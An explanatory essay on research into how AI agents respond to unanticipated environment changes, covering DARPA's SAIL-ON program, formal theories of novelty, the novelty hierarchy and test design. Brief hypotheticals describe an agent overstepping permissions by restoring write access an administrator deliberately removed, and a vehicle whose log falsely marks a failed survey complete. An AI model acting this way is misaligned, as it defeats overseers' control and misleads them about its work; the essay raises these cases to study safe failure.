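# Measuring how AI agents respond to changes their designers did not anticipate

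## What an unanticipated change is and what one can ask of an agent that meets it

Open-world novelty research is the study of what an artificial agent does when its surroundings change suddenly, without notice, and in a way that breaks the assumptions behind its design. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a chess program, a robot, or a language model that works through a computer's command line. Researchers alter an environment, put an agent into it, and measure what happens. Much of their vocabulary dates from 2019, when a US defense research program began funding this work.

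*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle built to work near the surface in coastal waters. The control software is the agent, and the water, seabed and living things around the vehicle are its environment. The software works well on the coast, but it depends on mostly unwritten assumptions, for example that sonar echoes give true distances, that the propeller turns freely and that nothing in the water attacks. Then the vehicle enters another region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls the propeller, sonar reflections come back distorted and strong currents drag the vehicle off course. Near a volcanic vent, the water pushes upward and chemical reactions degrade the batteries. Each of these changes is a novelty, meaning that it breaks an assumption on which the agent or its designers relied.

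The example resembles real cases. *A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2016) describes a class of long-range vehicles that the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute builds and operates. Over thousands of hours at sea, these vehicles had problems ranging from hardware malfunctions to an attack by a great white shark. Kelp on the tail and mud from the sea floor can upset their balance.

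### The working definition

The definition comes from *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for proposals by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It applies the word "novelty" to situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or how they interact. An explicit assumption might be a maximum depth in the vehicle's specification, while an implicit one is that sonar works at all. Implicit assumptions cause most of the difficulty because nobody has written them down to be checked.

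Whether a change is novel therefore depends on somebody's assumptions. A volcanic vent is not novel to a vehicle built to survey vents. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line. Its simplest example is an agent that saves its work to a directory it assumes is writable. If the directory is made read-only, that plan fails, but the change is not novel to an agent whose plan never used the directory.

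In a closed world, all possible situations are fixed in advance. Chess under its standard rules is closed because no sequence of legal moves leads outside its enormous set of possible positions. In an open world, situations outside the fixed set can occur. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) describes such worlds as settings where rules, payoffs or dynamics can change without warning. But the boundary between closed and open depends on which assumptions one considers. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) count as novel a style of attack that defeats strong Go programs by building cyclic formations of stones. The attack follows the rules of Go but violates an assumption about how opponents play.

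Holder and colleagues also narrow the problem to changes that arrive suddenly and unannounced, degrade the agent's performance, and leave it little time and little experience in which to recover. The agent therefore cannot switch to a prepared mode, as it could with advance notice, or learn the new environment from scratch, as it could with a month to spare. In Langley's formulation, the agent has some expertise that served well enough until now and limited experience of the changed environment. It must find when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Langley also assumes that the change lasts, because revising expertise for a passing disturbance would be wasted effort.

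DARPA's definition of novelty does not require harm to performance, and a novelty can be harmless. Holder and colleagues list as a chess novelty an opponent who starts to take more time over each move, which need not hurt a chess program. It seems best to use "novelty" only for the broken assumption and to treat suddenness, silence, harm and haste as the conditions that make a novelty hard to handle.

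### Four neighboring problems

Several branches of machine learning already study change, and a reader who knows one of them may suspect that open-world research is just a new name for it.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag single inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It stops there, whereas an open-world agent has to go on acting. The flag can also be unreliable, because the common methods measure how unsure the classifier is about its label, or how far its internal features lie from those of the training examples, and neither quantity establishes whether the input came from a different source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one of the two.

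*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for language-model agents roughly as improving over a long run of tasks without losing earlier skills. An open-world agent has to recover in the middle of its current task, so its success is measured differently. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers in that field judge success over the entire history of tasks, and their ongoing concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old learning.

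When self-driving cars meet unforeseen events, engineers collect those events from many vehicles, train a new version and send it out. An open-world agent must cope with such events by itself, as they happen. Ted Senator, the DARPA manager who started the SAIL-ON program, doubted that the engineers' method would work for military vehicles. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he called it impractical to collect millions of comparable miles off-road and in hostile territory.

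Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, can master changed rules if the agent can replay the changed world millions of times, but Langley's vehicle has one body and perhaps a few minutes. A more basic objection concerns how reinforcement learning usually describes the world, which is as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities and rewards that link them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports an argument by Lehman and colleagues that this formalism excludes "Knightian" uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability. If they are right, more practice within the formalism does not help with an event that the formalism cannot represent.

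Langley and, later, Holder and colleagues argue that no single older technique covers the whole task. They still expect a working open-world agent to combine several of these techniques with methods for monitoring plans and diagnosing faults.

### Rooks that move like bishops

Senator illustrated the whole task with a game of chess whose rules change partway through. The board might grow, the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns, or rooks might begin to move like bishops. The rook example is enough to explain the terms researchers use for an agent's response.

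Suppose a program has played thirty games of chess under the normal rules. In the thirty-first, the opponent's rook moves diagonally from h8 to e5, which is not on the program's list of moves it considers legal. The program detects the change if it now reports that something has changed. The report has to be correct, so a program that reported a change at every odd-looking move in the first thirty games gets no credit for eventually being right.

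Characterization is the agent's account of what has changed. If the opponent's rook moves diagonally, rooks may now move like bishops, they may have gained diagonal moves while keeping their straight ones, or the opponent may be free to break the rules. The program can test these explanations by trying to move its own rook up an open file. If the game rejects the move, only the first explanation remains possible. An agent can run such experiments because it acts on its environment, whereas a program that only labels pictures has to wait for someone to tell it the answer.

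Adaptation, which some papers call accommodation, means recovering performance after a change by revising a model, a plan or a strategy. Here the program would replace its rule for rooks, lower the value it assigns them (a rook that moves diagonally can reach squares of only one color) and drop any plan that requires control of a file. If it then wins about as often as before, it has adapted.

A different program might never have contained a rule about rooks. Before every turn, it gets the legal moves from the game and tries them out in simulation. Its results may hardly suffer after the change, although it revises nothing and has nothing to report. Resilience is performance that holds up in this way, without the agent revising anything. Holder and colleagues say that the SAIL-ON research program included such agents, whose approach did not depend on the details of what had changed.

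Senator presented the steps as a sequence in which the agent recognizes that the world has changed, characterizes the change, adapts its response and then updates its model of the world. This is a sensible design for an agent, and Langley's proposed components for monitoring, diagnosis and repair follow much the same order. But the resilient program skips every step and may still win, so the sequence does not describe how all agents succeed. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, set a higher standard than adaptation or resilience. They want open-world learners to be antifragile, meaning that the agent gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as an immune system does.

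### Noticing, improvising and failing safely

A person who has to rely on an agent outside the laboratory needs to know whether it notices an unanticipated change, whether it improvises well, and whether it fails safely when it cannot succeed.

Noticing covers detection and, where the agent can give an account of the change, characterization. Encountering the evidence is not enough, since Singh and colleagues find that language-model agents often run into signs of a change and still fail to diagnose it. Improvisation is a demanding kind of adaptation in which the agent recovers by means that nobody gave it or trained it to use for the task. Resilience does not count, however good the result, because an agent that succeeds only because a change happened not to affect it has not shown how it would handle a change that did.

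An agent fails safely if, when it cannot do the task properly, it stops or asks for help, stays within its permissions, avoids lasting harm and reports truthfully what it did and did not do. Researchers have studied safe failure less than the other questions. DARPA wanted systems that act "appropriately and effectively", but the measures that Holder and colleagues list for the program all concern detection or task performance. This omission matters little in a board game, where the worst outcome is a lost game.

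An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. Suppose kelp jams a vehicle's propeller halfway through a survey.

- A vehicle with good monitoring and nothing else records the jam within a minute, then keeps sending power to the propeller until the battery is flat and the vehicle is lost.
- A vehicle with a talent for trial and error registers no change. It finds that it can creep forward by making itself heavier and lighter in turn, with a pump that its designers installed only to adjust its balance. When the battery runs too low to finish, it presses on, sinks, and leaves a log that marks the survey complete.
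- A vehicle with a simple timer notices nothing and tries nothing new. After six hours without progress it drops a weight, floats up and transmits its position with the survey marked unfinished.

In an accident in Monterey Bay in September 2013, an underwater vehicle detected a failure but did not fail safely. The cause was a hardware fault, not a change in the sea, but the two kinds of cause can produce the same symptom. When a vehicle veers to one side, for example, Langley lists both a cross current and a misaligned propeller as possible causes. The Monterey vehicles have a sound routine for trouble. After most component failures, the vehicle ends its mission, drives to the surface and contacts the shore, and if it cannot reach the surface, it releases an emergency weight. In 2013, as Raanan and colleagues recount it, the screw that shifts the battery pack broke, and the vehicle dived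 nose-down into the seabed. About 53 minutes after the dive began, its software correctly identified a failure of vertical control, inflated the buoyancy package and dropped the weight. Neither measure brought the vehicle up, because of its pitch and propulsion, and it stayed underwater for 27 hours until it washed ashore 8 kilometers away.

Safety routines also depend on assumptions. "Go to the surface" works only if a lighter vehicle will rise and there is open water above it. In February 2024 Ran, a seven-meter research vehicle, failed to return from a mission under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration gave up the search after acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones had found nothing. Whatever went wrong, Ran could not float up and call for help while it was under the ice shelf.

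For software agents, the conflict tends to be between improvising and staying within permissions. In the example of the read-only directory, Singh and colleagues would count it as successful adaptation if the agent restored its own write access and then finished the task. A competent colleague would do the same if someone had locked the directory by accident. But if an administrator had locked it on purpose, restoring access would overstep the agent's permissions. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task would score both cases the same.

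The evidence on all three questions has the same limitation. Whoever writes a change into a test has already thought of it, so the change can surprise the agent and the people who built it, but not the person who wrote the test. Holder and colleagues concede this when they write that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered".

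## How theorists define and classify novelty

DARPA defines novelty as a violated assumption, but researchers who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a repainted chessboard counts, and the definition does not provide a list of changes to test. Theorists have tried to make the idea more exact in two ways. Constructive theories start with a description of an environment and define novelties as the results of altering that description. Implicit theories start with measurements and define a situation as novel if it differs enough from everything that came before, whatever produced it.

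### Altering a description of the world

Langley took the constructive approach. Four kinds of element describe any environment in this scheme, and a transformation can alter any of them.

- **Space and time** cover the number of dimensions, their extent, and quantities such as salinity that vary from place to place. A transformation might take water of constant viscosity and make the viscosity depend on location.
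- **Structures** are the objects in the environment, with their categories and attributes, and also what agents perceive and believe. A transformation might add a species.
- **Processes** change the structures over time. They include chemical reactions, the effects of an agent's own actions, and the perception that turns objects into sensor readings. A transformation might create a blind spot.
- **Constraints** are the laws of nature in that environment, together with the goals and social norms of the other agents in it. A transformation might change the rules of a race.

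Langley chose this design because learning can be seen as a search through possible models of the world, and a search needs operations that turn one model into another. The same transformations can then describe both changes to the environment and revisions to the agent's model. For example, an experimenter might add a reaction that degrades batteries, and the agent would have to find the matching revision.

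Langley did not give the scheme a formal notation. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) provide one in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, adapted from the languages used in automated planning. It has thirty elementary edits to the way a world works, such as adding an effect to an action or removing the trigger of an event, and a few more that alter the starting situations or the calculation of the score. One of their examples uses CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Four edits limit the total force the program can use: they create an allowance, set it to 100 at the start, forbid any push that exceeds what remains, and subtract the force of each push from it.

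This definition does not refer to any particular agent. Molineaux and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that if novelty depended on each agent's experience, two agents with different histories could never face the same novelty and could not be compared fairly. They accept that theories built around the agent are better for finding out how well prepared an agent is. They also acknowledge that their notation cannot express a change in what an agent is able to observe, such as a robot losing its satellite positioning signal.

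### Measuring novelty without producing it

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) took the implicit approach and gave observation a central place. They compare this approach to defining a shape by an equation. The equation x² + y² = 1 lets one check whether any given point lies on a circle, without explaining how to draw one. Similarly, their functions determine whether a given state is novel without specifying how to produce novel states. They consider this an advantage because they hold that any theory that generates its novelties must be incomplete.

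The framework has the following parts.

- **World space** contains the possible states of whatever part of the world bears on the task. Each state, w, is a list of numbers.
- **The perceptual operator**, P, turns a world state into what the agent receives, so that x = P(w). It includes sensors and any processing of their signals, and it counts as external to the agent.
- **Observation space** contains the possible observations x. An observation usually has fewer numbers than the world state behind it.
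- **The agent state**, s, is the agent's internal condition. A recognition function takes the observation and the current agent state and returns a new agent state and an action. Some agent states may be reserved for "this is new".
- **Experience**, E, is the set of world states that the agent has been through, whether or not it remembers them.
- **Dissimilarity**, D, measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A threshold, δ, sets how much difference still counts as "the same". World space and observation space each have their own measure and threshold, written here as Dᵂ and δᵂ, Dᴼ and δᴼ.
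- **Regret**, R, is the loss that an agent incurs beyond that of the best available action. World regret assumes full knowledge of the world, while observation regret compares the agent with the best one that receives the same observations.

A new world state w′ is a world novelty if

min Dᵂ(w, w′) > δᵂ, taken over all w in E.

In words, even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from the new one by more than the threshold. The state is an observation novelty if

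min Dᴼ(w, w′) > δᴼ, taken over all w in E,

where Dᴼ compares the states only after they have passed through the perceptual operator. Finally, there is an agent novelty if the recognition function puts the agent into one of its "this is new" states, or can find no state that fits. A classifier that confidently labels an airplane as a cat has found a state that fits, though the wrong one, so no agent novelty occurs.

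What counts as novel depends on the choice of D and δ, and Boult and colleagues note that any task allows infinitely many such theories. Establishing a world novelty also requires an oracle, an observer with access to the true state of the world. In experiments, the oracle is usually whoever labeled the data. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), for example, applies the framework to software that transcribes handwritten pages. Its world novelties are unfamiliar characters, writers or page backgrounds, and the page labels determine which are unfamiliar.

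### A pole on a cart

CartPole is a simple example. In the version that Boult and colleagues use, the world state includes gravity (9.8), the force of a push (10), the mass of the cart (1.0), the length of the pole (1.0) and a steady horizontal force on the cart (0). The program chooses a push every 0.02 seconds. It fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. It observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, so gravity is part of the world state but not of the observation.

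One could measure dissimilarity by subtracting the numbers of one world from those of another, but the result would depend on the units. A doubling of gravity is a difference of 9.8 in meters and about 32 in feet. Two runs in the same world would also look different merely because the pole started at a different angle. Boult and colleagues therefore compare what happens next. They take the four visible numbers x from a moment in the changed world w′ and set up the original world w with the same four numbers. In both worlds they apply the push a that an expert trained in the original world would choose. If V stands for the four visible numbers one time step later, then

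Dᴼ(w, w′) = average of (V(w, x, a) − V(w′, x, a))².

This measure is the expert's average squared error in predicting the changed world. The error is zero if the two worlds are identical, wherever the pole starts. It is above zero if gravity changes, because gravity affects the pole's next movement even though the program does not receive gravity as an input.

For regret, they set the loss ℓ to 1 if the next step breaks one of the limits and to 0 otherwise. The regret of a push a is then

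R(w, a) = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, b),

where b is the best push available in the world as it now is. If no push can save the pole, the regret is zero although the pole falls. Regret thus counts only avoidable losses, and only those that somebody has written into the loss function. An underwater vehicle that cannot finish its survey incurs no regret for leaving it unfinished. Whether it surfaced or sank will affect its regret only if the loss function includes the loss of the vehicle, so a measure of this kind captures safe failure only when its designers have put the relevant harms into it.

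Boult and colleagues then tested a near-optimal program that never adapts. Before each push, it simulates one step to the left and one to the right and picks the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. Its simulation always uses the original values, including gravity of 9.8 and a push of 10, even after the researchers changed the real ones.

As expected, the program's predictions got worse as the researchers made larger changes to the force of a push. But the researchers were surprised that it still balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of push forces, gravity values and pole lengths. It failed only near the extremes, where no program could have succeeded because a push was either too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately tipped the pole past the limit.

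A steady horizontal force, by contrast, lowered performance as it grew, and beyond 10, the strength of the program's own push, the pole was bound to fall. Boult and colleagues explain that such a force directly changes which push is right. The program only has to choose between left and right, and it simulates the result of each. Stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster in both simulations, so it seldom changes which push is better. A steady force of 6 to the right, however, turns the two pushes of 10 into net forces of 16 to the right and 4 to the left, so a program that still treats them as equal will often choose badly.

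A large change in the world therefore may not matter to the task. If an evaluator doubled gravity and the pole stayed up, that would be evidence of resilience but not of adaptation. Boult and colleagues use the regret of the non-adapting expert to determine whether a change matters. If that regret is zero, a near-optimal agent can safely ignore the change. If it is above zero, an agent can gain by revising its model, and a test can reveal whether it does.

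### When the world, the observation and the agent disagree

World novelty, observation novelty and agent novelty can occur separately, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. The examples in the table again use the underwater vehicle.

| Name | New in the world? | New in the observation? | Registered by the agent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar kelp slows the propeller, the motor readings shift and the software reports a change |
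| Ignored | Yes | Yes | No | The same readings shift, but the software treats them as normal |
| Imperceptible | Yes | No | Either | A chemical weakens a part of the hull that has no sensor |
| Faux | No | Yes | Either | A damaged cable garbles the sonar image of a familiar seabed |

These categories overlap in some cases. A garbled image that the software does not flag is both a faux novelty and an ignored one. A false alarm, which an agent raises when neither the world nor the observation is new, also counts as a faux novelty.

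False alarms can be as dangerous as missed changes. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) discusses planning software that engineers developed for an underwater vehicle in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when something in the world had changed. In the sea, noise produces many different readings for effectively the same situation. Software of this kind then reports one discrepancy after another and keeps making new plans, until the vehicle freezes, drifts off course or loses contact with its operators. The engineers solved the problem by grouping similar readings before the planner received them. In the terms of Boult and colleagues, they made the observation measure coarser. With a coarser measure, small but real changes can fall below the threshold and go undetected.

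Two more categories depend on regret. A managed novelty causes almost no regret, like the change in gravity for the CartPole program. A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret clearly differ. Boult and colleagues imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. World regret is high because a player who knew where the pendulum was could act in time, but observation regret is low because a player who sees only the four usual numbers could not have done better. They advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring, since otherwise an agent loses points for something it could not have known.

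Other researchers use "nuisance novelty" more loosely. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) suggests the term for a change to a missile that would most likely not affect the agent, which is closer to what Boult and colleagues call managed novelty.

### The eight types of the SAIL-ON hierarchy

The theories above define what counts as a novelty, but SAIL-ON, a program with many teams and several games, also needed a common way to sort them. Its researchers developed a list of eight types, which they call the novelty hierarchy. Holder and colleagues give the final version with examples from chess.

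| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
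| Interactions | Behavior that affects several things at once | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| Environment | Elements that belong to no particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes of state that no agent directly brings about | Captured pieces return after a delay |

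DARPA published a prototype of the list in 2019 as a starting point and warned that its levels might be in the wrong order, redundant or incomplete. According to Langley, the prototype had nine levels: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The final version no longer treats classes, attributes and representations as separate types. Instead, each of its eight types covers new classes, attributes or representations of its subject, so a new kind of opponent and a familiar opponent with a new trait both belong under "agents". The final version also drops capabilities and context and adds agents, actions and events. Doctor and colleagues print a version with "rules" in sixth place, meaning constraints on everything in the world, where the final version has "environment".

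Some novelties fit more than one type. A rook that moves like a bishop could be an object with a new attribute or an opponent with a new action. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* acknowledges this overlap and assigns each novelty to the type that fits best. Molineaux and colleagues found that teams in the program had applied different standards, and they wrote a formal test for each type. Under their test for objects, one more object of a familiar kind is not a novelty, and a new property counts only if it affects how the world works or how the task is scored. Under their other tests, a jolt of gravity every 20 time units belongs to the environment, but a wave of gravity that pulls only moving carts is an event, because the agent's actions help to trigger it.

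Even with formal tests, the type assigned to a change can depend on how someone chose to describe the world. Molineaux and colleagues report that such choices have moved a change from one type to another. They add that an agent that has learned its own description of the world might classify a change differently from a human observer, even if both descriptions fit everything observed so far. This weakens the hierarchy as a standard for characterization, because an agent could understand a change well enough to deal with it and still give the "wrong" type. SAIL-ON used the hierarchy for this purpose in its final phase.

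### Whether the types predict difficulty

DARPA hoped for a theory of novelty whose measures would match how difficult a change is for AI systems. The prototype's numbering offered a tentative ranking, which Langley turned into a testable hypothesis that agents should recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Langley also proposed that global changes hurt performance more than local ones but allow faster recovery, because an agent that encounters the change everywhere gathers evidence about it sooner.

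Later work by SAIL-ON's researchers gives little support to ranking the types of novelty by difficulty. Molineaux and colleagues expect difficulty to vary within every type, although they think the higher-numbered types may call for more sophisticated models of the world. They kept the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons. Doctor and colleagues report that the teams added separate grades of easy, medium and hard, which suggests that type alone did not determine difficulty. After the program ended, Holder and colleagues concluded that difficulty depended heavily on the agent and that there was no clear way to measure it in advance.

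In CartPole, for example, gravity and a steady horizontal force both seem to belong under "environment", yet the non-adapting program still works under large changes in gravity but fails under the horizontal force.

Two changes of the same type can affect a game differently, and the one that alters more of the board can matter less. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, consider changes of color in Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a color before building on any of them. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are both blue. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, a color not otherwise on the board, each becomes its own group, and whoever buys one can build on it immediately. If both turn lime green, the game stays the same in substance, and a program that cannot adapt can keep playing without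 trouble.

The types may still differ on average, but to predict the effect of a particular change, an evaluator has to know which facts the agent's decisions depend on.

### Novel to whom, and for what task

Most of this work implies that novelty is a relationship between a change, an agent, a task and a body of experience. The dissimilarity measure depends on the task because it should ignore differences that don't affect the task. Langley notes that a change in the color of the landscape may have no effect on an agent whose job is to collect objects. Novelty also depends on the agent's senses and internal states. Molineaux and colleagues avoid this dependence only by defining a different concept, the difference between two environments. Under DARPA's definition, that difference becomes a novelty when somebody has relied on the older environment.

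Theorists disagree about what should count as experience. Boult and colleagues include everything the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, tie novelty to memory instead. On their account, if a vehicle visited a volcanic vent last month but kept no record of it, the vent is novel when the vehicle returns, and remains novel on every visit until the vehicle forms a memory of it or learns about it some other way.

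Muhammad and colleagues also consider what an agent can derive from what it knows. Something is not novel to an agent that remembers it, or to one that has never encountered it but has already derived it. It is novel in practice if the agent could derive it only with far more time than it has, and novel without qualification if the agent could never derive it.

### A model that has read almost everything

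These definitions are harder to apply to a large language model, whose training data include much of what people have written. If all of this text counts as the model's experience, few changes that a test designer can describe will be far from everything in it. Senator's example of a rook that moves like a bishop has been public since 2019, and players have written about chess with altered pieces for much longer. Even a change that nobody has written about may be a combination of familiar parts, which the model could derive. The remaining novelties are mostly events after the training data end, private facts about particular places and systems, and things that nobody has yet described.

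Few evaluators could check this, however, because the developers of many leading models do not publish their training data. The formula for world novelty requires a comparison with the most similar state in the agent's experience, and outsiders cannot search for that state. The meaning of the comparison is also unclear, because somebody would have to decide how similar an account of a jammed propeller is to a state of the sea with a jammed propeller in it.

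If experience instead covers only the agent's current environment, from the start of its task, then novelty is common again. A language-model agent has surely encountered read-only directories in its training text, but it may still assume that a particular directory is writable. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) distinguishes novelty from surprise. An event is surprising if the agent's prior knowledge gives it a very low probability in its context, even if the event is of a familiar kind. Many of the changes that a language-model agent encounters will be surprising in this sense but not new in kind. They still count as novelties under DARPA's definition because they violate an assumption.

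The second reading seems more useful for judging agents at work. A model trained on a wide range of text is less likely to lack the facts it needs to understand a change, but it may still fail to connect those facts with the situation it faces before the task ends. This corresponds to the case Muhammad and colleagues describe, in which an agent could derive the answer only with more time. The failures of diagnosis that Singh and colleagues observed also support this reading.

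Broad training data also makes improvisation harder to establish. If a model gets around an obstacle in a clever way, it may have invented the method or recalled it from a forum post, and an evaluator without access to the training data usually cannot tell which. Noticing a change is easier to test, because the evaluator can change a fact that holds only in the test environment. Suppose that on one computer the command that normally copies files to a backup now deletes the oldest backup each time it runs. The model may have read a great deal about backups and faulty commands, but its training data could not have included the change to this computer, so the model can discover it only by observing what happens there.

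## Whether a test can contain a change that nobody anticipated

Some researchers conclude that no planned test can be truly open, because somebody has to think of every change or write the software that produces it. Boult and colleagues hold that if someone defines a set of worlds and lists the transformations between them, the result is "by definition, a closed world", however long the list. They are criticizing constructive theories of novelty, but the objection also applies to tests, since every test needs some way of producing its changes. Holder and colleagues come close to the same view in their remark about tasks "we have not yet considered".

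One can write the argument out as follows.

1. Every change in a test comes from a person who wrote it down or from a procedure that a person wrote.
2. The changes that people have written down and the changes that their procedures can produce make up a definite set, which exists before the test begins.
3. A world is closed if all its possible situations belong to such a set.
4. So every test takes place in a closed world.
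5. An unanticipated change can occur only in an open world.
6. So no test contains an unanticipated change, and test results are no evidence of how an agent would respond to one.

Given the definition of a closed world, it is hard to dispute that every test takes place in one, but the claim that unanticipated changes occur only in open worlds is weak. The rules of Go determine every legal position, yet the cyclic attack on strong Go programs broke an assumption of the people who built them. Boult and colleagues speak of an "enumerable" set, which means that somebody could list its members in some order so that each turns up eventually. All possible computer programs form such a set, because they can be listed from shortest to longest. That list includes every program that anyone will write in the next hundred years, and nobody has anticipated those programs. A closed world in this sense can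 therefore contain many things that no one has thought of.

The last step of the argument is also unsupported. An engineer can learn how strong a bridge is from loads she chose herself. Similarly, we may learn about other changes from a test with chosen ones, depending on how the two are related, which the definition of a closed world does not specify.

### Anticipated by whom?

Calling a change "unanticipated" is incomplete without saying who failed to anticipate it. At least four parties matter: the agent, the developers who built it, the evaluator who runs the test and judges the result, and whoever wrote the software that produces the changes, called the novelty generator.

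Suppose a programmer writes a generator that swaps the effects of two computer commands, and on one run it happens to pick the commands for copying and deleting files. The programmer foresaw that some pair of commands would be swapped, but not this pair. The evaluator, who started the run without looking at the choice, knew only that something would change. The agent's developers assumed that commands do what their manuals describe, and the agent acted on the same assumption. Neither the developers nor the agent anticipated the change, while the programmer and the evaluator anticipated it in part.

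*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) addresses which of these parties must be surprised for a test to be worthwhile, and many later test designers have adopted its answer. It distinguishes two kinds of generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. System-centric generalization applies to situations that the system itself has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization applies to situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The two are the same if the developer is counted as part of the system.

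Chollet includes the developer because a developer can build knowledge of a situation into a program that has never encountered it. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Developers can work out such puzzles in the abstract and write the solution into the code. In Chollet's view, the developers are then the ones solving the test. Similarly, a developer who had read Senator's example of the rook that moves like a bishop could add a routine for that case. The program would then recover immediately the first time it encountered such a rook, and a measure based only on the program's own history would give it full credit for generalizing.

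A system can get a good score through knowledge written in by hand or through practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge table of situations with a good action for each, and handles any new situation by looking up the most similar entry. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to deal with situations far from its entries. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the game Dota 2, showed the same weakness. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

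Chollet's two definitions require that the tasks be unknown to the system and to its developers, but not to the evaluator. This answers the argument above, because a change that the evaluator foresaw can still test an agent whose developers did not foresee it.

The choice of evaluator still matters, because evaluators can only pick changes that occur to people like them. If developers and evaluators have read the same papers and played the same games, the developers may guess many of the changes without any leak. DARPA's call for proposals suggests poker in which sevens suddenly become wild, and most people who set out to alter poker would soon think of something similar. Keeping a change secret ensures that nobody told the developers about it, but they may still have thought of it themselves.

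### A space of changes, its members and their effects

A novelty generator can produce changes that its author did not individually anticipate, although the author still has to anticipate the space of possible changes. For instance, the notation of Molineaux and colleagues has thirty elementary edits, which allow 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of four edits, more than any author would read through, even before anyone chooses the objects and numbers the edits apply to. In its call, DARPA preferred generators whose output nobody can predict over software that picks from a long list of prepared situations.

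A person who writes every change in a test by hand may not foresee what those changes will do to a particular agent. Boult and colleagues chose the new values of gravity in CartPole themselves, and the result still surprised them.

This reply to the argument is sound but has two limits. The first is that developers can prepare for a whole space of possible changes without knowing which ones will appear in the test. Chollet criticizes two game-based tests, CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, on this ground. Both give an agent levels it has never played, but the program that generates the levels is public, so developers can produce as many practice levels as they like. The agent therefore needs only what Chollet calls robustness, the ability to cope with "known unknowns". He contrasts this with flexibility, the ability to cope with situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen.

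The size of a space is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to prepare for. The difficulty depends on whether solving one member helps with the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds small games whose rules and goal the player must discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the designers checked pairs of games for overlap. They asked whether a single program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. A similar check might show that a generator of 810,000 changes produces only a few dozen that really differ.

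A generator is also limited by what its author holds constant, often without noticing. A generator for Monopoly may change the prices, the colors and the dice, but it will probably not change who is entitled to give the program orders, or make the message that reports the dice arrive after the move is due. Those assumptions hold in every game it produces, however many it produces. Boult and colleagues acknowledge the general point in their formal framework, noting that the real world may change in ways that lie outside everyone's assumptions, including the oracle's. A generator can surprise its own author with a particular change or with the effect of a change, but it cannot vary something the author never made variable, except through a programming error.

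### A firewall between evaluators and developers

In its 2019 call, DARPA complained that researchers who built solutions were also creating the novelty used to test them. Holder and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work in their retrospective on the SAIL-ON program. When one group does both, the changes are not truly unanticipated, and the experiments do not accurately measure what the agent can do in an open world.

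For this program, DARPA chose six teams to evaluate agents and ten to design them, and hid the planned changes and the schemes for generating them from the design teams. An organization could bid for both roles, but it had to submit separate proposals and explain how it would keep its agent from gaining an advantage on changes produced by its own generator. DARPA suggested blocking information between the organization's two groups, or testing its agent only in domains (settings such as Monopoly or CartPole) that other teams had built. DARPA was also concerned about unintentional bias, in which a generator favors one approach because its author works near people who use it.

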